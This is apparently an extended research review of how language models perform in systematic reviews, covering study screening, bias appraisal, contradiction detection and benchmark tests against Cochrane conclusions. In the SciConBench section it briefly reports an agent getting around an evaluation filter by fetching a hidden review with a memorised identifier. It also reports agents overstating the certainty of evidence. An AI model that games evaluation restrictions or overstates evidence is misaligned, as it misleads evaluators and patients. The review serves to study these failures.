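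The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code. Recall fell as the input grew longer, and the models did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. To notice such an omission, a model has to decide which of the many details in the code should have been in the paper, without any cue from the text. A similar problem arises between studies when one paper doesn't report a condition that another paper shows to be important.

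Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider the missed cases more harmful than the false alarms, because a short list of problems may lead readers to believe the rest of the paper is sound.

ContraCrow checks every claim it extracts, so it doesn't have to choose where to look. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per query in 2024, so checking the roughly 34 claims in a typical paper would have cost about $34 to $103. Kokkas and colleagues estimate that biomedical journals publish a million articles a year, and checking all of them at those prices would have cost roughly $34 million to $103 million.

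### What newer models have changed

No one seems to have repeated the ContraCrow experiment with a newer model, so its results describe systems from 2024. Tests of other tasks show some uneven progress. In the code test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on real discrepancies than the older and smaller GPT-5 Mini. In the figure test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 successful reviews. It identified the conflict in 15% of its reviews without help, while the other five models together did so in less than 1% of theirs. In the separate run, where the figure was named, its rate rose to 45%, but from only 31 reviews.

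The choice of model also mattered in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI systems that review papers. Replacing a GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4, and changing nothing else, significantly improved detection of contradictions that another model had inserted. The paper cautions that such contradictions may not resemble genuine errors.

Models newer than these may do considerably better. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to help with grading but did not test them as reviewers.

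Newer agents still miss many papers when they search. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked seven deep research agents, which plan searches and write cited reports, to find the studies behind a published table of calcium-binding measurements. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Experts had used 19 studies, and the best agent missed about half. Older models often invented references, but five of the seven agents did not.

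Access to journals may matter as much as the model. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents look for the 102 articles in a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The agents found 82 and 79 of the articles with a university library login, and 42 and 15 without one.

The effect on contradictions is larger than these numbers show, because a system that starts from a question has to find both of the opposing papers. If the conflicting pairs were spread at random among the 102 articles, an agent that found 82 articles would have both sides of about 64% of the conflicts. An agent that found 42 would have both sides of about 17%, and one that found 15 would have both sides of about 2%.

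## How reliable are systematic reviews made with language models?

Systematic reviewers search broadly to avoid missing studies, then discard most of what they find. They query several databases, read every title and abstract, read the full text of the studies that remain, and appraise each included study for bias. Language models can now do part of each step. A mistake at any step can remove a dissenting study or give it the wrong weight.

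### Searching the databases

Review teams search with long queries that join alternative names with OR and required ideas with AND. For the invented stroke drug from the first section, the query might be (drug name OR brand name) AND ("stroke" OR "cerebral haemorrhage"). If the team forgets "cerebral haemorrhage", it misses every paper that uses that term but not "stroke". A model can suggest alternative names and draft the query, which a person edits before running the search.

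Language models do badly when asked to name the studies for a review from memory. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard tried to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews. The models recalled at most 13.7% of the references and invented between 29% and 91% of the ones they gave.

Systems that query databases do much better. TrialMind, which covers searching, screening and extraction, found 71% to 83% of the studies in a benchmark of 100 published reviews, while baseline queries written by people found only 14% to 23%. But those queries must have been much weaker than the searches behind the reviews, because the review teams had found the studies in the first place. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evidence on such tools, Elicit had higher precision but lower sensitivity than completed review searches,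 and its results varied when people repeated a search. Lower sensitivity is a problem for anyone looking for contradictions, since a short list of relevant papers may well leave out the one that disagrees.

Models can also fail to select the right papers after finding them. *The 52.7% Problem* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) describes MetaSyn, a benchmark built from 442 reviews and about 140,000 articles. It includes decoys that look eligible but break one of the review's rules. Retrieval could find 90.9% of the correct studies, but the systems were still "alarmingly unreliable" at selecting them.

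### Screening titles and abstracts

Selecting studies is hard partly because so few records are relevant. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records. On average, the review teams included 2.94% of the records they found.

Normally two people screen each record independently and a third settles disagreements. Two reviewers can still miss up to 3% of the relevant papers, and a single reviewer up to 13%, according to research cited in *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (2024). When a language model does the screening, it receives the title, the abstract and the review's criteria, and answers "include" or "exclude", often with a reason. People then read what the model kept, or check its decisions against their own.

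Studies of screening usually call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for the share of irrelevant records that the screener excludes. Kataoka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 LLM-based screening models with a pooled sensitivity of 81% (95% interval 62% to 92%), though some single studies report 96% to 100%.

The prompt affects how many relevant papers a model finds when screening records. Kataoka and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to favour inclusion and tested it on five public datasets. Its recall was 94% to 100%, but its precision was only 2% to 15%. This can still save a lot of work. If a search returned 2,928 records, 29 of them relevant, a model with 97% recall and 5% precision would pass on about 560 records, including 28 of the 29. A stricter prompt would leave fewer records to read but miss more of the relevant papers. Newer models aren't necessarily better. None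 of nine other models beat the reference model's recall of 96.1% on the dataset used for tuning, and the most recent ones tended to have lower recall and higher precision.

The wording of the criteria also strongly affected the results when Delgado-Chaves and colleagues tested 18 models on three biomedical reviews, according to Cruz and colleagues.

Sensitivity estimates are unstable when few records are relevant. If 2% of 1,000 records are relevant, a model has only 20 papers to find. A model that finds all 20 has a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 83%, so this result is compatible with the upper range of the pooled figure.

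Accuracy is misleading when few of the papers screened are relevant, as *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) shows with data from Delgado-Chaves and colleagues. One review had 172 relevant papers among about 4,500. The small model Gemma 7B excluded every paper and had an accuracy of 96.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant papers and had an accuracy of only 91.8%. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers.

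Madeyski and colleagues propose a score that weights a missed paper ten times as heavily as a wrongly included one. On a set of 9,695 software-engineering articles, the model with the highest accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant papers, while the model with the best new score missed 5.8%. The same experiment can therefore yield a very good or very bad sensitivity, depending on how the researchers choose the best model.

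Language models still make screening errors when they read the full paper. Kataoka and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.87 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this stage, across six meta-analyses in thoracic surgery. ChatGPT 5.0 also reached 0.87 on 170 articles from another review, but it kept 30% of the ineligible ones. A system based on GPT-4 kept 97.6% of the eligible papers, but also more than half of the ineligible ones.

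### How a dissenting study disappears

Suppose three of the relevant studies contradict the rest, and a model keeps each with probability 0.81. If the decisions are independent, it keeps all three with probability 0.81³, or 0.53, so the chance of losing at least one is about 47%. The table shows the same calculation for other sensitivities.

| Screener | Sensitivity | Chance of losing at least one of three |
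|---|---|---|
| Models, pooled estimate | 0.81 | 47% |
| Models, lower limit | 0.62 | 76% |
| Models, upper limit | 0.92 | 22% |
| One reviewer who misses 13% | 0.87 | 34% |
| Two reviewers who miss 3% | 0.97 | 9% |

If a model then screens the full texts with a sensitivity of 0.87, each study has a 70% chance of passing both stages, and the chance of missing at least one of the three rises to 65%.

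Losing one study can hide an entire conflict. Without trial C, the other two invented trials both seem to show that the drug works, and nothing in the finished analysis would prompt a reviewer to look for C.

If a model judged each study independently, it would exclude all three dissenting studies less than 1% of the time. But if the model misjudges something the three have in common, it may exclude them together. In the extreme case, where it keeps either all three or none, it excludes all three 19% of the time.

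### Why models and reviewers disagree

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, June 2026) gives reasons to expect such shared errors. It compared the decisions of people and models on more than 1,000 papers from six software-engineering reviews. The main models were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its table lists 108 disagreements. In 49, the model excluded a paper that the reviewers wanted, and in 59 it kept one they didn't.

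The most common cause of disagreement, in about a third of cases, was a wrong inference about a paper's topic. The next most common was that a paper touched on the review's subject without making it the main focus. Some disagreements were about what a term covers. For example, one model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry, but the reviewer counted any company that develops software. In other cases the abstract left out the expected words. In a review of expert judgement in estimating project effort, a model rejected a paper on effort estimates because the abstract didn't mention expert judgement, but the reviewers kept it to be safe.

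Keywords also led the models to keep irrelevant papers. In a review of women in open-source software, one model kept a paper about managing type 1 diabetes because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

These causes depend on vocabulary, which studies with similar results may share. If high doses of the stroke drug cause bleeding, the trials that found this might report "intracranial haemorrhage". A model that reads "stroke" narrowly could exclude all of them.

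Mäntylä and colleagues recommend running several models and concentrating human checks on borderline papers. The rule for combining the models' decisions greatly affects how many papers are kept. In one review of 445 papers, a person included 33. Keeping every paper that either of two models accepted would have left 228, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any mention of relevance to industry as evidence that a study was conducted in industry. Requiring three models to agree left 43. Accepting a paper on one model's decision is less likely to exclude dissenting studies, but it saves far less work. Requiring agreement suited the researchers, who wanted a quick overview of the most notable cases.

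The reviewers were not always right either. Mäntylä and colleagues put five of the disagreements down to human error.

### Appraising the risk of bias

When two trials contradict each other, reviewers need to know which to trust more. For randomised trials they often use RoB 2, a checklist that covers the assignment of patients to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting. Two reviewers usually judge each area separately and then resolve any disagreements. A model takes the paper and the checklist and returns a rating for each area, which a reviewer can accept or correct.

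The best results come from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao and colleagues developed at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) compared its ratings with adjudicated human ones for 345 studies, using Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The system scored 0.98 on RoB 2, 0.95 on a checklist for observational studies, and 0.74 on one for studies of diagnostic tests.

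Other results are more modest. Cruz and colleagues cite a test on 30 trials in which models correctly judged individual areas 84.5% to 89.5% of the time. If a model made independent errors on 13% of judgements, about half of all trials would have a mistake in at least one of five areas. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review*, a study based on Cochrane data, found that accuracy varied by area. The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose models are not ready to appraise studies on their own. Combining them with people may help on simple checklists, but it helps much less when the task needs judgement about context.

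Contradictions are a concern for reviews made with language models because they often depend on context. For example, a trial in which many patients dropped out may still be sound if they left for reasons unrelated to the treatment. A model could also agree with human reviewers on most trials but judge the few disputed ones poorly, and no one seems to have measured performance on those separately.

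### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database. *Nature*'s *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025) reports that this took two days. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) equates it to 12 work-years, assuming each review takes a year.

The researchers first tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original teams' final decisions as the reference.

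| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |

In data extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the human researchers 79.7%.

For the 12 Cochrane reviews, the system processed 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people had checked the results, new meta-analyses showed that the effect became statistically significant in two reviews and was no longer significant in one.

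These results are impressive, and the extra studies matter more than the speed, because a review that lacks nearly half of the eligible studies may lack those with conflicting results. But some of the 50 additional studies may have appeared after the original searches, since the exercise updated the reviews as well as reproducing them. The changes in significance are also hard to interpret, because a very small shift in an estimate can make it gain or lose significance, as the meta-analyses of statins showed.

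The human screeners in the comparison missed 18% of the relevant papers, more than the 13% that a single reviewer may miss, so they were a weak stand-in for a Cochrane team, which has two people screen each record. The figure in "work-years" is also rough, because the time from registering a review to publishing it includes waiting and writing, while otto-SR sped up particular steps.

A model may also have seen published reviews during training, so Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to design tests that guard against such leaks. Having seen the reviews could have helped the system identify the studies they covered, but it can't easily explain how the system found eligible studies that the reviews did not include.

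*Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, an opinion piece from Cochrane, makes the broader argument that reviewing is not purely computational, because specialists have to define a useful question, judge relevance, interpret the results and verify what a model produces. The design of otto-SR partly answers this objection, since two people reviewed every discrepancy in the Cochrane exercise, but that means the changed conclusions came from a model and people together. Even at a specificity of 97.9%, a system that screened 146,276 records would wrongly keep about 3,000 of them, which people or software would then have to remove.

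Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. More broadly, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies in this field rarely had safeguards that readers could verify.

### Teams of agents

Newer systems divide a review among several agents, each with its own instructions, and try to leave a record that a person can inspect.

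In PARIS, a coordinating agent runs 15 specialised agents that take a review from its first question to a draft manuscript. The agents communicate only through saved files, so a researcher can trace each decision. Ordinary programs handle retrieval and calculations. The system stops three times so that a person can decide on borderline papers, judge whether the collection is adequate and approve the outline.

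Before any writing starts, PARIS also gives the collection a score out of 100, based partly on how the papers cite and resemble one another. In a review of chatbots and student learning, the researchers searched again because the collection had few older studies. The number of studies from before 2023 rose from 1 to 19, and the score rose from 74.6 to 81.9. This kind of check can reveal a gap in coverage, but it isn't designed to detect conflicting findings.

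Cruz and colleagues tested PARIS on only two reviews. The one about chatbots included 100 of 388 records (26%), and the one about AI methods for reviewing included 123 of 131 (94%). Both shares are far above the usual few percent, which suggests that the searches were narrow or the screening lenient. The audits found incomplete retrieval, counts that changed as they passed between agents, and human checkpoints whose decisions went unrecorded or were left to the system. Only another agent judged the quality of the output, and Cruz and colleagues say that a comparison with human reviews is still to come.

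ReviewPilot has been tested more rigorously. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built it to turn a researcher's criteria into detailed screening guidance, which the researcher can edit. For each record, a model gives a reason and chooses one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The system drops only records with the two lowest labels, and researchers can reverse its decisions.

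Xue and colleagues ran ReviewPilot on 5,614 records from expert reviews of Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika. The experts had included 854 of these records. Xue and colleagues compared ReviewPilot with a single simple prompt and with an earlier system, AgentSLR. ReviewPilot had the best macro F1 with all three models they tried, reaching 0.776. Macro F1 averages the F1 for included papers and the F1 for excluded ones, so a system can raise its score by rejecting irrelevant papers more reliably.

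Xue and colleagues note that their averages don't isolate the share of relevant papers kept. It is possible to work this out from two figures they do report, the average recall for the two classes and the share of records retained:

sensitivity = share retained + (4,760 / 5,614) × (2 × average recall − 1)

There were 4,760 irrelevant records. With GPT-6 Luna, ReviewPilot kept 27.4% of the records and had an average recall of 0.861, which gives a sensitivity of 0.886.

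| Model | Simple prompt: relevant papers kept | Simple prompt: records left to read | ReviewPilot: relevant papers kept | ReviewPilot: records left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% | 35% | 89% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95% | 45% | 87% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% | 54% | 91% | 29% |

ReviewPilot saves reading, but with every model it misses more relevant papers than the simple prompt does. With DeepSeek, it missed about 109 of the 854 relevant papers, while the simple prompt missed about 42. By the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance of missing at least one of three dissenting studies from 14% to 34%. A team that cares about contradictions might therefore prefer the simple prompt, despite its lower F1.

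Even these figures may overstate the system's performance, because Xue and colleagues refined it using scores on the same records. They also ran each combination only once.

A review can also lose papers because the software can't obtain their full text, which has nothing to do with the model's judgement. In a separate review of language models in biomedicine, ReviewPilot kept 1,705 records after screening but could not obtain the full text of 336, about a fifth. Researchers can add the missing files by hand. If they don't, the review may lose as many studies to missing files as to poor screening.

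### Cochrane's trial of AI tools

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that the current way of doing reviews is "not sustainable". Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used a review automation tool. Many had abandoned one, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

Cochrane set up the CESAR study to find out how reliable systematic reviews made with language models are. Its design comes from adaptive platform trials, which researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments against one shared control group. They could drop a failing treatment and add a new one without starting again. CESAR applies the same idea to software tools, which might be obsolete by the time a conventional study finished.

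Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a study that randomly allocates AI tools across 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It compares a control team working without AI, a team using a tool, and the tool alone at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. The researchers also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change.

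The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane chose from 48 submissions. otto-SR made the shortlist of nine. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and says he has no personal connection with either company.

For screening, a tool must be dropped from the study if its estimated sensitivity is below 80% or if the upper limit of its 95% interval is below 95%. The pooled estimate of 81%, with an upper limit of 92%, would pass the first test but fail the second, as would ReviewPilot's results with all three models. For data extraction, a tool must also be dropped if major errors exceed 3%.

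Gartlehner and colleagues based these limits partly on a survey of what people who produce and use reviews expect, because the field has no agreed standard for acceptable performance. They also plan to check how each error affects the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. Gartlehner says no one has yet measured how often AI errors change a review's conclusions. For detecting contradictions, the effect of errors on the conclusions matters more than their number, since missing one trial that disagrees may distort the conclusions more than missing ten that agree.

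The study may be too small to settle the question. The 12 reviews that Cao and colleagues reproduced originally included 64 studies, or about five each. If the CESAR updates are similar, 15 of them would contain about 80 eligible studies. A tool that found 76 of these would have a sensitivity of 95%, with an interval from about 88% to 98%. The four studies it missed could each be the only dissenting study in a review, so up to four reviews could be affected. Cochrane (2026) said in September that it expected the first findings later in the year.

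## Do models reach the same conclusions as expert reviews?

CESAR mainly tests the separate steps of a review. In four other tests, researchers asked models the questions that published reviews had answered and scored how closely the models' final conclusions matched the reviewers'.

The tests differ mainly in what the model is given. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2025) supplied the studies behind each review. Ha, Favre and Portet (*MedMeta*, 2026) supplied the studies' abstracts. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, 2026) had agents search the web, and Gumus (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026) had agents search two databases of medical papers.

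| Test | Source | What the model is given | Questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEvidence | Polzak and colleagues | The studies | 284 | 62.4% correct |
| MedMeta | Ha and colleagues | The studies' abstracts | 81 | 3.17 out of 5 |
| SciConBench | Jung and colleagues | Web search | 268 | F1 of 0.508, or 0.337 with the review hidden |
| EvidenceAgentBench | Gumus | Search of PubMed and Europe PMC | 65 | 0.895 out of 1, or 0.570 with the review hidden |

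The scales measure different things, so these scores can't be compared with each other.

### When the model has the studies

Polzak and colleagues turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into questions about whether a treatment makes an outcome more or less common than the comparator does. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. The models received the full text of each study if its licence allowed, and otherwise the abstract. The researchers discarded questions that could not be answered from the supplied text.

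Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 was close behind with 60.4%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly.

Accuracy rose substantially as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then levelled off. Models trained to reason step by step did not consistently beat the others, and extra medical training usually lowered accuracy. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

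Accuracy also rose with the GRADE certainty of the evidence. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. One question was whether daily testing in schools led to more or fewer COVID-19 infections than ten days of isolation. The rate ratio in the only study was 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The model also used the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

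Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak evidence. The COVID-19 example fits that conclusion, but models may do worse on weak evidence partly because they simply avoid the answer "uncertain", which reviewers mostly give when the evidence is of very low certainty.

No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions that rested on a single study, so combining studies was not the only difficulty. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported. For questions with only one study, the 92% mostly shows that the model gives the same answer twice.

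The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to describe each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on certainty, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. With this prompt, the models answered from their own summaries, so they may have lost details they needed.

A model can answer correctly in this test without detecting a disagreement between studies. One of the reviews combines two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, with risk ratios of 0.24 and 0.55 two years after vaccination. The gap is far larger than chance would explain (z is about 4.5, and I² is 95%). But risk was lower with the vaccine in both trials, so "lower" is correct whether or not the model detects the difference in the size of the effect.

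### Should a model reject false findings?

In MedMeta, the models wrote their conclusions in prose. Ha and colleagues chose 81 meta-analyses from 2018 to 2025, with a median of 11 abstracts each. Three language models scored each model-written conclusion against the published one, from 0 to 5. A score of 3 means the main finding is right but details are missing, 2 means the conclusion misrepresents the core of the original, and 0 means it contradicts the original.

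| Model | Title only | Title only, reasoning in steps | Correct abstracts | Negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

The best score, 3.17, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it searched for relevant abstracts among 25,000. It scored almost as well when given exactly the right ones, and it scored 2.90 even without reading any studies. It may have memorized some of the meta-analyses in training, or predicted their conclusions from their titles. The abstracts helped the weaker models more.

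Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have had an advantage because Ha and colleagues had used it to select the meta-analyses. They kept those it classified as having conclusions that a reader could work out from the abstracts.

For the last column, Ha and colleagues had a model reverse the findings, so that an effective treatment appeared ineffective. Every tested model wrote a coherent conclusion from the false findings, and scores fell to about 1. The researchers call this a universal vulnerability and say the models act as "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners".

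But the prompt instructed the models to base the conclusion strictly on the supplied text and not to introduce outside knowledge, so a model that followed it perfectly would contradict the published conclusion and score close to 0. The false findings were also hard to recognise, because the instructions for writing them asked for medically plausible results. If all 11 abstracts on a little-known drug report that it doesn't work, a careful human reader would believe them too.

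The models' own knowledge was also a weak reason to reject the abstracts' findings. When given only the title, the models scored between 1.3 and 2.1, so their conclusions were usually wrong on the main point. A model that relied on its own knowledge instead of 11 consistent studies would often reject true findings, as Claude Opus 5 did in the logic puzzle when the evidence conflicted with familiar biology.

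It is still reasonable to want a warning in some cases. If the abstracts reported that smoking prevents lung cancer, a useful assistant would summarise them as asked and add that they contradict a large body of other research. MedMeta doesn't test this well, because the score depends only on similarity to the published conclusion. A fairer test would reverse two or three of the 11 abstracts, so that a model could notice the conflict from the evidence itself without relying on memory.

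### Scoring a conclusion fact by fact

SciConBench is much larger than the other tests, with 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews. Its main experiment used 268 reviews that appeared after the training data of the main proprietary models ended. Jung and colleagues scored each answer as follows:

1. A model turns the review's stated objective into a question.
2. An agent searches for evidence and writes a conclusion of one paragraph.
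3. A model splits the agent's conclusion into short statements with one piece of information each, called atomic facts. It does the same with the reviewers' conclusion.
4. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares each of the agent's facts with the review's abstract and plain-language summary. It labels the fact supported, contradicted or not supported. "Not supported" covers anything that these texts don't settle.
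5. GPT-5.4 mini also checks how many of the reviewers' facts the agent's conclusion contains.

The scores are

factual precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

factual recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion contains

and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose an agent's conclusion has 30 facts, of which the review supports 13, contradicts 2 and doesn't settle 15. Precision is 13/30 × 28/30, or 0.40. If the reviewers' conclusion has 10 facts and the agent covers 3 of them, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.34. These numbers are close to the averages for OpenAI's o3-deep-research when it could not see the review.

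To find the highest score an answer could realistically get, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews. These scored 0.95, so the scoring method deducts little from an answer identical to the reviewers' conclusions. But a second team of experts would choose different details and words, and would probably score well below that.

### Hiding the published answer

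An agent with web access can find the Cochrane review and repeat its conclusion. To measure whether agents can combine evidence themselves, the researchers also ran a clean-room evaluation, in which software hides the published answer. The software removes search results that come from Cochrane's site, have "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, or appeared after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

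Agents sometimes get around such filters. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a memorised identifier to retrieve one review from a database, and the researchers then blocked that method.

The table shows average F1 scores. The two deep research agents always search, so they have no score from memory.

| System | Memory only | Web search, review available | Web search, clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |
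| o4-mini-deep-research | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system did worse in the clean room, where a filter blocks sources that reveal the answer. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance with unfiltered access comes from finding the answer. The filter also hides some legitimate evidence, such as a trial report that cites an older Cochrane review, but this probably explains little of the drop. In a manual check of 150 search results and pages, about 93% of the blocked items were blocked correctly.

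In the clean room, models scored barely higher with search than from memory. The largest gain among the models in the table was 0.022, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with search. This may be because the agents read a smaller model's summaries of web pages instead of the pages themselves, and summaries often leave out the conditions and numbers that a synthesis needs.

Newer models have made some progress. In a September 2026 update, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The update used 185 reviews published from July 2025 onwards, so the gap between 0.411 and the earlier 0.337 measures improvement only roughly. The newer models may also have seen some of these reviews in training.

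### How serious are the contradictions?

Between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions in the main experiment contradicted the review at least once, depending on the system and the conditions, but only 3.6% to 8.4% of the individual facts did. A long conclusion has more chances to contain a contradiction. GPT-5.1 with open access had the highest rate of contradictory conclusions, 84.0%, and averaged 54 facts per conclusion. The small agent DR Tulu had the lowest rate in the clean room, with 16 facts per conclusion, although a larger share of its facts contradicted the review (5.3%, compared with 4.3% for GPT-5.1).

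Small grading errors also add up over many facts. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of sound facts as contradictions, about 45% of conclusions with 30 sound facts would seem to contain at least one contradiction.

Some of the contradictions were still serious. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, is a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low or very low certainty.

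Another example, on surgery for bleeding in the brain, is harder to judge. The agent o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues count the agent's statement as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But a newer analysis that pools more data can point to a benefit even when earlier studies found no significant one, as with trials A and B in the first section. The agent's statement could therefore be true, though it would mislead a patient about the current evidence.

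The researchers read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to find where the errors arose. They found synthesis failures in 18 and problems with finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

### Products that patients and doctors use

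Jung and colleagues asked three public products the same 268 questions without hiding the reviews from them. The products were Google AI Overview, which writes the summary above Google's search results; AI Mode, Google's conversational search; and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Facts that contradict the review | Conclusions with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
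| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |

OpenEvidence did best, slightly ahead of o3-deep-research with open access, but still left out about half of the reviewers' facts. The omissions may matter more to a doctor than the contradictions, for example if a conclusion covers pain relief but leaves out side effects.

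The reviews were available to the products, so the researchers infer that the products fail at synthesis. The audit can't establish this because it collected only the finished conclusions, which don't show whether a product had opened the review. Unlike most people's searches, the questions also named the population, treatment and comparator precisely, and asked for a paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. Patients usually ask vaguer questions, which may be harder to answer well.

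### When an agent reads the current review

EvidenceAgentBench recorded which sources the agents opened. Gumus wrote 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and ran four freely downloadable models on a laptop. Each answer earned points for the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, suitable wording, harms and relevant sources, and lost points for faults such as citing a paper the agent had never retrieved. A score below 0.6 counted as a failure.

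| What the agent did with the current review | Answers | Failed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | 639 | 2.3% | 0.930 |
| Retrieved it without reading it | 16 | 12.5% | 0.750 |
| Never retrieved it | 114 | 29.8% | 0.663 |

All 15 failures among agents that had read the review came from penalties for citations. None would have failed on content alone.

The difference also appears between runs of the same question. On 42 questions, the agents read the review in some runs and not in others, and they scored 0.32 higher on average when they had read it (95% interval 0.25 to 0.38). Comparing runs of the same question matters because the agents were not assigned at random to read the review, so the reviews they missed might have belonged to harder questions.

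Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the logs from SciConBench, where synthesis failed far more often than retrieval. The abstract of a Cochrane review usually states the effect, its interval and its certainty, which account for most of the points in EvidenceAgentBench. An agent that copies them correctly passes, whereas SciConBench also counts every smaller fact that an agent omits or adds. The agents in EvidenceAgentBench retrieved only 4% to 6% of the papers that the reviews cited, so when the review was available, they were mostly reporting the experts' synthesis.

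Even agents that had read the review often worded its conclusion too strongly. The scoring rules follow GRADE practice, which uses "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low-certainty evidence. Agents lost the point for wording more often than any other point, in 19% to 33% of runs depending on the agent. In 78% of the answers that lost it, the wording was too strong for the level of certainty. Usually the answer gave an acceptable level of certainty but didn't word the conclusion to match, for example by calling the evidence low-certainty and writing that the drug "reduces" pain.

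Some of these cases are worse than others. Nearly half of the overstated answers were plain statements that a treatment makes little or no difference. Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether such answers deserve a penalty. There is a good argument for keeping the penalty, because low-certainty evidence of no difference can miss a real effect.

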